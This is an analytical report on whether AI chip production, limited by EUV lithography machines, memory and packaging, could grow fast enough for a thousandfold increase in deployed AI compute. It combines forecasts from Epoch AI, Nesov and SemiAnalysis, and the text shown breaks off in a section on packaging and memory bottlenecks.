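# Could AI-driven industrial growth expand chip production fast enough for a thousandfold increase in compute?

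## The question and how AI chips are made

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its supply has grown severalfold a year in the 2020s, but some forecasters think that pace cannot last. They attribute the growth to AI companies spending more every year, to those companies taking over chipmaking capacity that had served phones and personal computers, and to each generation of chips doing more work per dollar. The first two sources of growth are limited, they argue, because spending cannot keep multiplying in an economy of limited size, and once AI chips fill the most advanced factories, there is no more capacity to take from other customers. Another thousandfold increase after about 2030 would then take decades, unless AI automates factories, power supply and chipmaking so thoroughly that industry starts to grow explosively.

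For the slow version of that future, Vladimir Nesov (2025) roughly estimated in *Slowdown After 2028* that the compute used in the largest training runs would grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. An increase that takes about six years from the release of ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years to repeat.

### Compute and its doublings

Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. They measure a training run by its total number of operations (FLOP). By Nesov's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on roughly 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each capable of 0.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Together the chips had a peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so a day at that peak would come to about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Deployed compute is the combined speed of all the AI chips installed and running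 at a given time. Factories add to this stock every year, and it shrinks as old chips are retired.

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so at a steady pace it takes ten times the doubling time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is a doubling every nine months. If that pace held, ten doublings would take seven and a half years.

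Better chips alone would deliver a thousandfold increase far more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that rate, if annual spending on AI chips stayed constant, the total computing power bought each year would take about 25 years to grow a thousandfold. It may take longer, because part of the past gain came from chips that work with less precise numbers, down from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little or no room to go lower.

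### From silicon wafer to data centre

Most companies that sell AI chips design them and hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips under contract, to make them. One foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate, smaller manufacturing chain.

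Suppliers slice a bar of very pure silicon into thin discs called wafers, usually 300 millimetres across, and polish them. A fab, the factory that turns wafers into chips, then builds up the circuits one layer at a time. Li (2023) described the cycle in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. Machines first deposit a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material and coat it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a kind of stencil for that layer, and its optics shrink the pattern onto the resist. The fab washes away the loosened resist and etches the uncovered material with gases or chemical baths. Where the design calls for it, a beam of charged atoms then alters how well the silicon conducts, which creates transistors, the switches that do the computing. Fabs repeat these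 steps hundreds of times, according to imec's *How are microchips made?*, first to build the transistors and then the metal wiring that connects them.

Many firms supply the chemicals and tools for this cycle. Fujifilm, Dow and JSR make photoresist, for instance, and Lam Research makes etching systems. But one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used in volume production. Fabs print the finest layers with these machines and the coarser ones with older deep ultraviolet machines. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that a leading-edge wafer has about 70 lithography layers, about 20 of which need EUV. (Leading-edge chips are those made with the most advanced processes in volume production.) He also said that ASML relies on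 few companies for its key parts. Its San Diego subsidiary Cymer builds the light source, which fires a laser at droplets of tin, and the German firm Carl Zeiss makes the most important mirrors that focus the light.

A wafer's time in the fab runs from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months, depending on the complexity of the chip, according to ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry. The work has to happen in a cleanroom, because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. The air there is about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. Cleanroom space is expensive and slow to build. TSMC owns roughly 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic chips, which compute rather than store data. Its main competitors are Samsung and Intel.

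A finished wafer holds dozens of large AI processors. Epoch AI estimates that testing them and sawing the wafer into separate pieces, called dies, takes one to four weeks. Some dies don't work, and the share that do is called the yield. If a wafer holds 60 dies and 45 work, the yield is 75%. Raising the yield to 90% would give 54 working dies, or 20% more chips from the same machines.

Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that sits beside it and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it in their own fabs. By the end of 2025, this memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie, Wang and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that it needs about three times as much wafer capacity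 per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio could approach four with the generation arriving in 2026.

Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. In TSMC's main method, CoWoS, the parts sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon with much denser wiring than a conventional package allows. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. Packaging has its own yield, because a failure at this stage can scrap a good processor and good memory. TSMC does most of the work, ASE and Amkor do some, and Intel sells a rival method.

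The slowest of these stages limits overall chip output, and which stage is slowest keeps changing. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory later in 2025. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

Server manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards with ordinary processors, more memory and networking equipment, and stack the boards in racks. They link many chips together because a large model needs more than one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, split its model across 160 chips to serve its users, according to Patel. The racks go into a data centre, which supplies electricity and cooling. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are among the largest builders of data centres. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Cooling and other equipment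 also use power, so a data centre that draws a gigawatt (a billion watts) can run somewhat fewer than a million chips. People in the industry therefore often count chips by the gigawatt.

A data centre takes less than a year to build, and Patel said that Amazon had finished some in eight months. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. An order that needs a new fab therefore takes three to five years to fill, compared with months for one that fits within existing capacity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* focuses on this lead time, the delay between ordering a plant and getting its output. AI developers once needed only to rent a modest number of chips, but later they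 had to buy tens of thousands, and further growth now requires new data centres and more fabs.

So far they have avoided much of the wait by taking over production lines that TSMC built for other customers. Epoch AI estimated that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. They could get more by outbidding phone makers. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, the generation to which most new AI chips are moving, at just under 60% in 2026 and projected 86% for 2027. Part of the jump from 11% arises because Epoch AI counted only AI processors, across the 3- and 5-nanometre generations, whereas SemiAnalysis looked at the 3-nanometre generation alone and included the networking chips and ordinary processors that go into AI servers. But if AI already uses about 60% of a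 fixed output, taking all of it would multiply AI's supply of those wafers by only 1.67, which is less than one of the ten doublings.

### Machines that make machines

An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once automated factories can build more automated factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, set out the idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Today, extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so the supply of workers limits growth. If AI could direct robots well enough to do all physical work, factories could build robots and more factories, which could build more in turn, and output would compound. In their account, a whole set of factories would reproduce itself, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have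 to copy itself. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what every industry buys from every other to calculate the maximum self-reproduction rate. This is the fastest steady growth an economy can reach if it reinvests all its output. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

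People disagree about whether chipmaking could keep up with such an economy. When Binder published an earlier and more technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a reader objected that leading-edge chips might be the bottleneck, because extra money may not be enough to scale up such a complex sector with such long lead times. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip sector. Binder added that the calculation applied to an economy already arranged for fast growth, unlike today's, and that chipmaking still needed a closer look. This answer is reasonable for an economy that needs chips only to run its robots. It is less convincing when the goal is a thousand times as much compute, because chips are then the main product, and a delay that hardly slows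 the growth of steel or machinery could determine whether the goal is met.

This report first defines what would increase a thousandfold and from which year. It then estimates how many AI chips today's supply chain can make and the doubling time of an automated industry in general. It uses these estimates to examine whether fabs could keep pace with the rest of industry, how much more compute each lithography machine could provide, and whether power, materials or building sites would run short first. It also applies the same arithmetic to a concrete plan, Terafab, a chipmaking project that Elon Musk announced in 2026. It then adds up the delays and doublings to estimate how many years the increase would take, and finally considers whether compute that arrives so late would still matter.

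## Defining the thousandfold target

How long a thousandfold increase takes depends on which quantity increases. It could be the compute used in a single training run, the computing power of the chips made in a year, or deployed compute.

### Choosing what to multiply

Training runs have grown fastest. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a thousandfold increase takes just over four years. But a developer can enlarge a run without adding to the world's supply of chips, by renting a bigger share of them or running them for longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Suppose OpenAI and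 Anthropic together hold 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five, after which they could grow little faster than the total.

Yearly production measures factory output more directly, but it doesn't show how chips accumulate. When output grows 2.5-fold a year, nearly all the chips in use are recent, and the whole stock equals about 13 months of production at the current rate. If growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year and chips lasted five years, the stock would settle at about 29 months of production. The slowdown alone would therefore raise the ratio of stock to production by a one-time factor of 2.2.

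Deployed compute limits how much AI the world can train and run at one time. Companies cannot raise the total by outbidding each other for existing chips, so it is the best target for a question about industrial growth.

### The starting point

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed on 8-bit numbers of an H100, Nvidia's most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

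Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025 and about 20 million by the end of that year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the mid-2025 total would have grown to about 31 million by mid-2026. If buyers take one quarter to install chips, about 31 million H100-equivalents were running in the autumn of 2026. A thousandfold increase would bring the total to about 31 billion.

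The starting figure is uncertain. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips have 90% confidence intervals that span a factor of about two. The count also leaves out chips from some smaller designers and doesn't subtract retired chips, although retirements matter little while most of the stock is new. If the true figure were 20 million, the target would fall to 20 billion, but reaching it would take the same number of doublings.

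Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of useful work, which depends on memory and networking too. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that total capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The choice of starting year matters more. Forecasters who expect a slowdown usually count their next thousandfold from about 2028 or 2030. If deployed compute grew 2.5-fold a year for three more years, it would reach about 480 million H100-equivalents in late 2029, and a thousandfold increase from there would mean 480 billion, four doublings beyond the 2026 target. Starting in 2026 has the advantage of using an estimate of existing chips as the base.

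### What drives the growth

The compute that factories add each year equals the number of wafers they make, times the share that goes to AI, times the computing power per wafer.

AI's share of chip production cannot pass 100%, which limits how much growth can come from raising it. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used roughly 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025. Using all of them would multiply the supply of wafers for AI chips by about eight, or three doublings. The four largest designers of AI chips already used over 90% of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so almost all further growth in those parts needs new capacity.

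The number of wafers has no such ceiling, but more wafers require more fabs and more EUV machines. Computing power per wafer also keeps rising, though more slowly than performance per chip, which Epoch AI finds has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Part of that gain comes from using more silicon per chip. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large dies in one package. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the arrival of very capable AI, assumed annual growth of 1.35-fold from chip efficiency and 1.65-fold from chip production, or 2.2-fold combined.

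| Hardware measure | Yearly gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 1.6-fold | Epoch AI, since 2015 |
| Performance per unit of chip area | 1.35-fold | AI 2027, baseline assumption |
| Performance per dollar, across chip generations | 1.3-fold | Epoch AI, since the early 2010s |
| Performance per dollar, average of chips sold | 1.49-fold | Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 |
| Performance per watt | 1.3-fold | Epoch AI, Nvidia's A100 (2020) to B200 (2024) |

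If performance per unit of area rises 1.35-fold a year, 2.5-fold annual growth in compute requires the wafer area used for AI to rise 1.85-fold a year. Companies can get part of that increase for a while by diverting capacity from other customers, but afterwards all of it has to come from new capacity.

### Nesov's slowdown argument

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* compares the systems that developers use for their largest training runs. GPT-4's system provided 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022. By 2024, developers were using about 100,000 H100s, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to reach about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2026, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips. The increase from 2022 to 2026 would be roughly 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year.

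Most of this growth came from larger budgets. A 2024 system cost $4 billion to $5 billion, including buildings and networking. Nesov put the cost of Abilene at $22 billion to $28 billion, an increase of 2.35-fold a year. Price-performance also improved 1.42-fold a year, as the cost of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s fell from about $45,000 to $22,000 in two years.

If costs kept rising at that rate, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov called the first figure borderline plausible and thought the second probably impossible unless AI had by then become far more capable. The 2028 system would run at about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, roughly 2,000 times as fast as the system that trained GPT-4.

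Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only through better price-performance. At 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until around 2050. Each doubling would take 25 months, compared with less than seven before.

The argument is about single systems, but it also applies to deployed compute. If the world spends a constant amount on AI chips each year, the compute added each year grows only as fast as price-performance, and total deployed compute eventually grows at the same rate.

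### Margins and hardware progress

One reader of the post reached a milder slowdown by starting from chip supply. The reader estimated growth in the largest training systems by multiplying the growth rates of performance per unit of chip area, AI chip production, and the share of chips that one system uses. For the years to 2028, these rates were 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5, giving about 3.4-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's figure. Later the share would stop rising, production would grow about 1.3-fold a year because it would depend on new fabs, and hardware would improve about 1.2-fold a year, so the largest systems would grow about 1.55-fold a year.

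Nesov then arrived at nearly the same number by projecting spending. The largest projects of the dot-com boom around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each spend about $80 billion a year. If budgets grew by a similar factor after 2028, investment would rise about 1.1-fold a year. Multiplied by 1.4 for annual gains in price-performance, that means compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. Nesov thought a painful contraction in the early 2030s would come first.

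Nesov and the reader disagreed about how much compute buyers could gain from lower chip designers' profits. Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make, so competition could give buyers more compute for the same money. The reader expected performance per dollar to rise about fourfold as Nvidia's margin shrank, which would save about four years at 1.4-fold growth a year. Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of a system's total cost, because buildings, power and networking also cost money, and that removing them would save 2.8 years out of 22.5. Later data support the view that margins are large. Epoch AI found that in late 2025 Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at its sale price. On either estimate, though, the saving would happen only once and would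 not speed up later growth in performance per dollar.

Another reader argued that the slowdown could be worse, because hardware improves through ever-greater spending on chip research, which companies fund from growing chip sales. If sales stopped growing, research budgets would too, and progress might fall to nearly zero. Nesov answered that chip research takes many years to pay off, so the spending of the 2020s could still be producing gains in the 2030s, and that the other parts of a data centre could get cheaper even if chips did not. Nesov also described 1.4-fold a year as a reference point to adjust from, which seems the right way to treat it. If price-performance improved only 1.2-fold a year on flat budgets, a thousandfold increase would take 38 years.

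### Longer lead times

Epoch AI's argument about lead times predicts a slowdown even if investors have the money. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they don't know what it will earn. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. Epoch AI estimated how long a company must wait for compute at each scale of investment:

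| What the company must do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

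Each tenfold increase adds about a year of delay on average, and the delays accumulate. In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, its stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer waits would postpone this to around 2035.

Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be half as large. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size usually take about two years, and automation might shorten construction further. The rule is also uncertain above $300 billion, where the table ends. If the pattern continued, three more tenfold steps would add three years to the wait. But companies can build many fabs side by side, and the hundredth need not take longer than the first unless equipment suppliers fall behind.

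### The forecasts in 2026

AI spending kept growing rapidly in 2026. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies had been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year and were planning similar growth for 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In November, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, well above the 2.2-fold growth in its lead-time projection.

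This doesn't refute the lead-time argument, because both companies rent most of their compute and could grow by taking a larger share of what others had built. It does make a $140 billion training system in 2028 look more plausible than it did when Nesov wrote, as does the rise in Anthropic's annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A $770 billion system in 2030 still looks less plausible, because it would cost more than three-quarters of what the whole industry was on course to spend in 2026. The largest spenders also have little spare cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

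Nesov's estimate of how fast systems grow has held up well. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Nesov's price-performance figure of 1.4-fold a year is harder to judge. It falls within the 90% confidence interval of Epoch AI's estimate (1.49-fold, with an interval of 1.36 to 1.66), but that estimate rests largely on one change of chip generation. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. At the rates in that interval, a thousandfold increase on a flat budget would take between 14 and 22 years.

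Growth in world supply has slowed somewhat. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but the latest yearly figure is 2.6-fold. In October Epoch AI also saw signs that quarterly additions were growing more slowly than their average of 2.5-fold a year. This slowdown was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, whose sales were not yet in the data. Supply has still grown faster than AI 2027 forecast. AI 2027 projected 40 million H100-equivalents for 2026, and the total would reach about 42 million if sales in the second half of the year only matched those in the first.

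### Years to a thousandfold

At a steady growth factor *g* per year, a thousandfold increase takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln *g* years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Years to 1,000-fold | From autumn 2026 | From the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (flat budgets) | 25 months | 20.5 | 2047 | 2050 |
| 1.55-fold (slowly growing budgets or new fabs) | 19 months | 16 | 2042 | 2045 |
| 2.5-fold (the pace since 2024) | 9 months | 7.5 | 2034 | 2037 |

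A mixed path is more realistic than any of these rows. If deployed compute grew 2.5-fold a year until late 2029 and 1.4-fold a year afterwards, it would reach a thousand times its 2026 level in about 2042. The shift from young chips to a stock of mixed ages could bring that date forward by about two years.

The 2.5-fold annual growth in the fastest row is roughly what would result if spending rose 70% a year and each dollar bought 1.49 times as much compute as the year before. Over seven and a half years, better chips would supply a factor of about 20, and spending would have to supply the other 50. Annual spending that started at $1 trillion would reach about $50 trillion, nearly half of world economic output in 2026. Epoch AI similarly concluded that once the leading developers have absorbed the rest of the world's AI compute, growing fourfold a year would require total capital spending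 to more than double annually. It judged this feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

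## Calculating what today's chip supply chain can make

Spending on that scale would buy more compute only if factories could make the chips. In the March 2026 interview, Patel argued that EUV machines would become the main limit by 2030 and calculated how many gigawatts of AI chips they could support each year. The calculation uses only a few inputs, so a reader can repeat it with other figures.

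### From gigawatts to EUV machines

Patel started with Rubin, the generation of chips that Nvidia planned to release in late 2026. Filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers made on a 3-nanometre process, 6,000 made on an older 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer needs about 20 exposures, or passes through an EUV machine, so the 55,000 wafers need about 1.1 million exposures.

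Patel estimated that all the wafers together need about 2 million exposures, but did not break down the remaining 900,000. A 5-nanometre wafer needs 10 to 14 exposures, according to the Live in the Future blog post *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year*. Subtracting the exposures for the 5-nanometre wafers from the 900,000 leaves about five for each memory wafer.

| Wafer type | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
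|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1,100,000 |
| 5-nanometre logic | 6,000 | about 12 | about 70,000 |
| Memory | 170,000 | about 5 (implied) | about 830,000 |
| All wafers | 231,000 | | about 2,000,000 |

Memory therefore accounts for about 40% of the EUV work behind each gigawatt.

By Patel's figures, an EUV machine exposes roughly 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so over the 8,760 hours in a year it makes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 590,000 exposures. Producing a gigawatt of chips every year takes 2,000,000 exposures, which requires 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 = 3.4 machines. Patel rounded this up to 3.5. Together, those machines cost about $1.2 billion and last for many years, while a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. AI companies could pay several times the current price for EUV machines with little effect on the cost of compute, so a shortage would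 have to come from limits on how fast ASML can build them.

Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. If all of them made AI chips, at 3.5 machines per gigawatt of yearly output, they could support 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

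Much of the growth in this forecast comes from taking machines away from other uses. Patel expected American data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that takes 70 machines, or about a quarter of those installed. Growth from 20 to 200 gigawatts would therefore come from a fourfold increase in AI's share of the machines and a 2.5-fold increase in their number. Data centres outside the United States already use some of the other machines, so world supply would increase less than tenfold.

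### Testing the inputs

Patel's 75 wafers an hour is far below the speeds ASML specifies. The recent NXE:3800E can process 230 wafers an hour and the older NXE:3600D 160, according to Live in the Future. The blog post assumed an average of 200 wafers an hour over 7,000 productive hours, which gives 1.4 million exposures per machine each year. At that rate, a gigawatt would need only 1.4 machines, and 700 machines could support 490 gigawatts a year.

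Patel's figure fits the industry's output better. Epoch AI estimated how many wafers TSMC sold by dividing its revenue from each process by the price of a wafer, then scaled up to include other manufacturers. It estimated that the world made about 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers and 2.4 million 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. At 20 exposures per 3-nanometre wafer and 12 per 5-nanometre wafer, these needed about 57 million exposures.

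If memory and all other chips together needed as many exposures as these logic wafers, the roughly 250 machines in use would have made about 115 million exposures, or 460,000 each. If they needed twice as many, the average would be 690,000, still only half of the blog post's figure. Machines fall short of their specifications partly because the rated speed assumes a fixed dose of light, and layers that need more light take longer. Machines also wait for other steps in the fab, and chipmakers reserve some machines for developing new processes.

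Changing the number of exposures per wafer has a smaller effect. Versions of TSMC's 3-nanometre process need 19 to 25 exposures, and its 2-nanometre process needs 20 to 22, according to Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026). At 25 exposures per 3-nanometre wafer, a gigawatt would need about 2.3 million exposures in total. Memory could raise the total. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in July 2026 that memory makers were replacing multiple passes through older machines with single EUV exposures, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). If a memory wafer needed eight EUV exposures, a gigawatt would need about 2.5 million.

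Patel also acknowledged that some of the machines would still be used to make chips for phones and personal computers. The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with results rounded to the nearest ten gigawatts.

| Change to Patel's inputs | Machines per gigawatt a year | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 210 |
| 25 exposures per 3-nanometre wafer | 3.8 | 180 |
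| 8 exposures per memory wafer | 4.3 | 160 |
| 460,000 exposures per machine a year | 4.3 | 160 |
| 1.4 million exposures per machine a year | 1.4 | 490 |
| Half the machines serve other customers | 3.4 | 100 |

Only a higher machine speed would raise the result much, and judging by the wafer data, Patel's speed assumption was roughly right for 2025. The figure of 200 gigawatts a year for 700 such machines is therefore closer to a ceiling than to a forecast of what AI companies would receive.

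However, the machines are getting faster, which Patel left out to keep the calculation simple. Chipmakers can also upgrade the machines they already own. Live in the Future calculated that raising the average speed of about 280 installed machines from 200 to 230 wafers an hour would add as much capacity as 40 new ones. Demand for upgrades is strong, and ASML's sales from servicing and upgrading installed machines rose from €2.76 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to €3.29 billion in the third. But a faster machine raises a factory's output only if the factory's other equipment keeps pace, as Nordqvist (2026) pointed out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*.

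### ASML's output and plans

ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, by Live in the Future's count. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 machines. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was investigating a further 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 and then 110. These figures cover standard low-NA machines. Chipmakers are only beginning to use the newer high-NA type in production.

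ASML planned the same percentage increases for its deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which print many of a chip's other layers. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* put the resulting output at 170 machines in 2027 and 220 in 2028, up from 130 in 2026.

These plans have changed quickly. Days before the July announcement, Live in the Future summarised a Reuters analysis that put ASML's 2026 target at 60 EUV machines and its maximum output without more factory space at 90 a year. Fouquet then told analysts that ASML could reach 110 by making better use of its existing cleanrooms. According to StatementDog's transcript, chief financial officer Roger Dassen described 85 machines in 2027 as a balance between customer demand and what ASML had so far asked of its suppliers, and said ASML would look for ways to build more if customers needed them. The 2027 figure was therefore partly a demand forecast,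 and ASML had not yet tested how much faster it could build.

Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported that by October, ASML no longer expected its planned output to meet demand in either year and was looking for ways to raise output in 2028 by more than the planned 30%. Some customers had asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. These requests are weaker evidence of demand than orders, because customers can still change their plans.

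Patel's forecast was slightly above ASML's plans for 2026 and below them for later years. The middle of Patel's range implies that chipmakers had 275 machines at the start of 2026. If they retire none, and ASML builds 65 machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028, they will have 755 by the end of 2030, enough for about 215 gigawatts a year. If ASML's output instead keeps growing 30% a year after 2028, it will build about 185 machines in 2030, and the total will reach about 860, enough for roughly 245 gigawatts a year.

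Faster machines would add to this. Dassen said that ASML would ship 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026, and that together they would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines. Each would therefore do about 12% more work on average. If every machine built from 2027 to 2030 had the same advantage, the gain would equal about 60 extra machines. Upgrades equal to another 40 would bring the total to the equivalent of about 960 machines, or 275 gigawatts a year.

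EUV machines shipped late in 2030 would add almost nothing to that year's output, because a new machine takes four to six months to install and test at the customer's fab, according to Live in the Future. All these totals also assume that every machine is used for AI.

Even if yearly shipments grew 30% a year, the number of installed machines would rise from 340 at the end of 2026 to 860 at the end of 2030, or about 26% a year. The installed base grows more slowly than shipments because most of it consists of machines from earlier years. ASML's current plans therefore fall far short of the 85% yearly growth in AI's wafer area that would sustain the recent pace of compute growth, unless machines keep being shifted to AI from other uses.

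### Packaging, memory and cleanrooms

EUV machines did not limit the supply of AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of silicon, memory and packaging went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips. It multiplied the number of chips each company sold by the amount of each component in a chip, allowing for yield. It then compared the results with total supply some weeks before the sale, when factories would have made the parts.

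The table sets the resulting shares beside Epoch AI's estimates of total supply.

| Component | Supply in 2024 | Supply in 2025 | Growth | Four designers' share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging (wafers a month at year-end) | 35,000–40,000 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold | Over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory (sales) | $18 billion | $35 billion | 1.9-fold | Over 90% |
| 3- and 5-nanometre logic (wafers a year) | 2.5 million | 3.8 million | 1.5-fold | About 12% |

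The shares are approximate. Most chip designers do not publish sales of individual chips, so Epoch AI inferred them largely from revenue. It had no usable inventory data for Google and Amazon, so it probably slightly underestimated their use of components. The memory figures are in dollars, so part of the growth may reflect higher prices. But no plausible correction would close the gap between 12% and 90%.

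The bottleneck keeps moving because every AI chip needs logic, memory and packaging. Suppose factories could make enough logic for 30 gigawatts of chips a year, enough memory for 12 and enough packaging for 10. They could finish only 10 gigawatts a year. Doubling packaging capacity would raise output only to 12, because memory would then be the limit. Companies then invest in memory, and something else becomes scarce.

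Parts of the supply chain also differ in how long they take to expand. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 37,500 a year later, and Epoch AI expected roughly 100,000 by the end of 2026. Even with this expected sevenfold increase in three years, analysts still expected packaging to be a constraint through 2027, according to Live in the Future. More memory requires new fabs, and Fouquet said the very large fabs that memory makers were planning would open in phases over several years. Memory makers are also buying more of ASML's machines. ASML expected its system sales for memory to grow over 75% in 2026, compared with over 25% for advanced logic.

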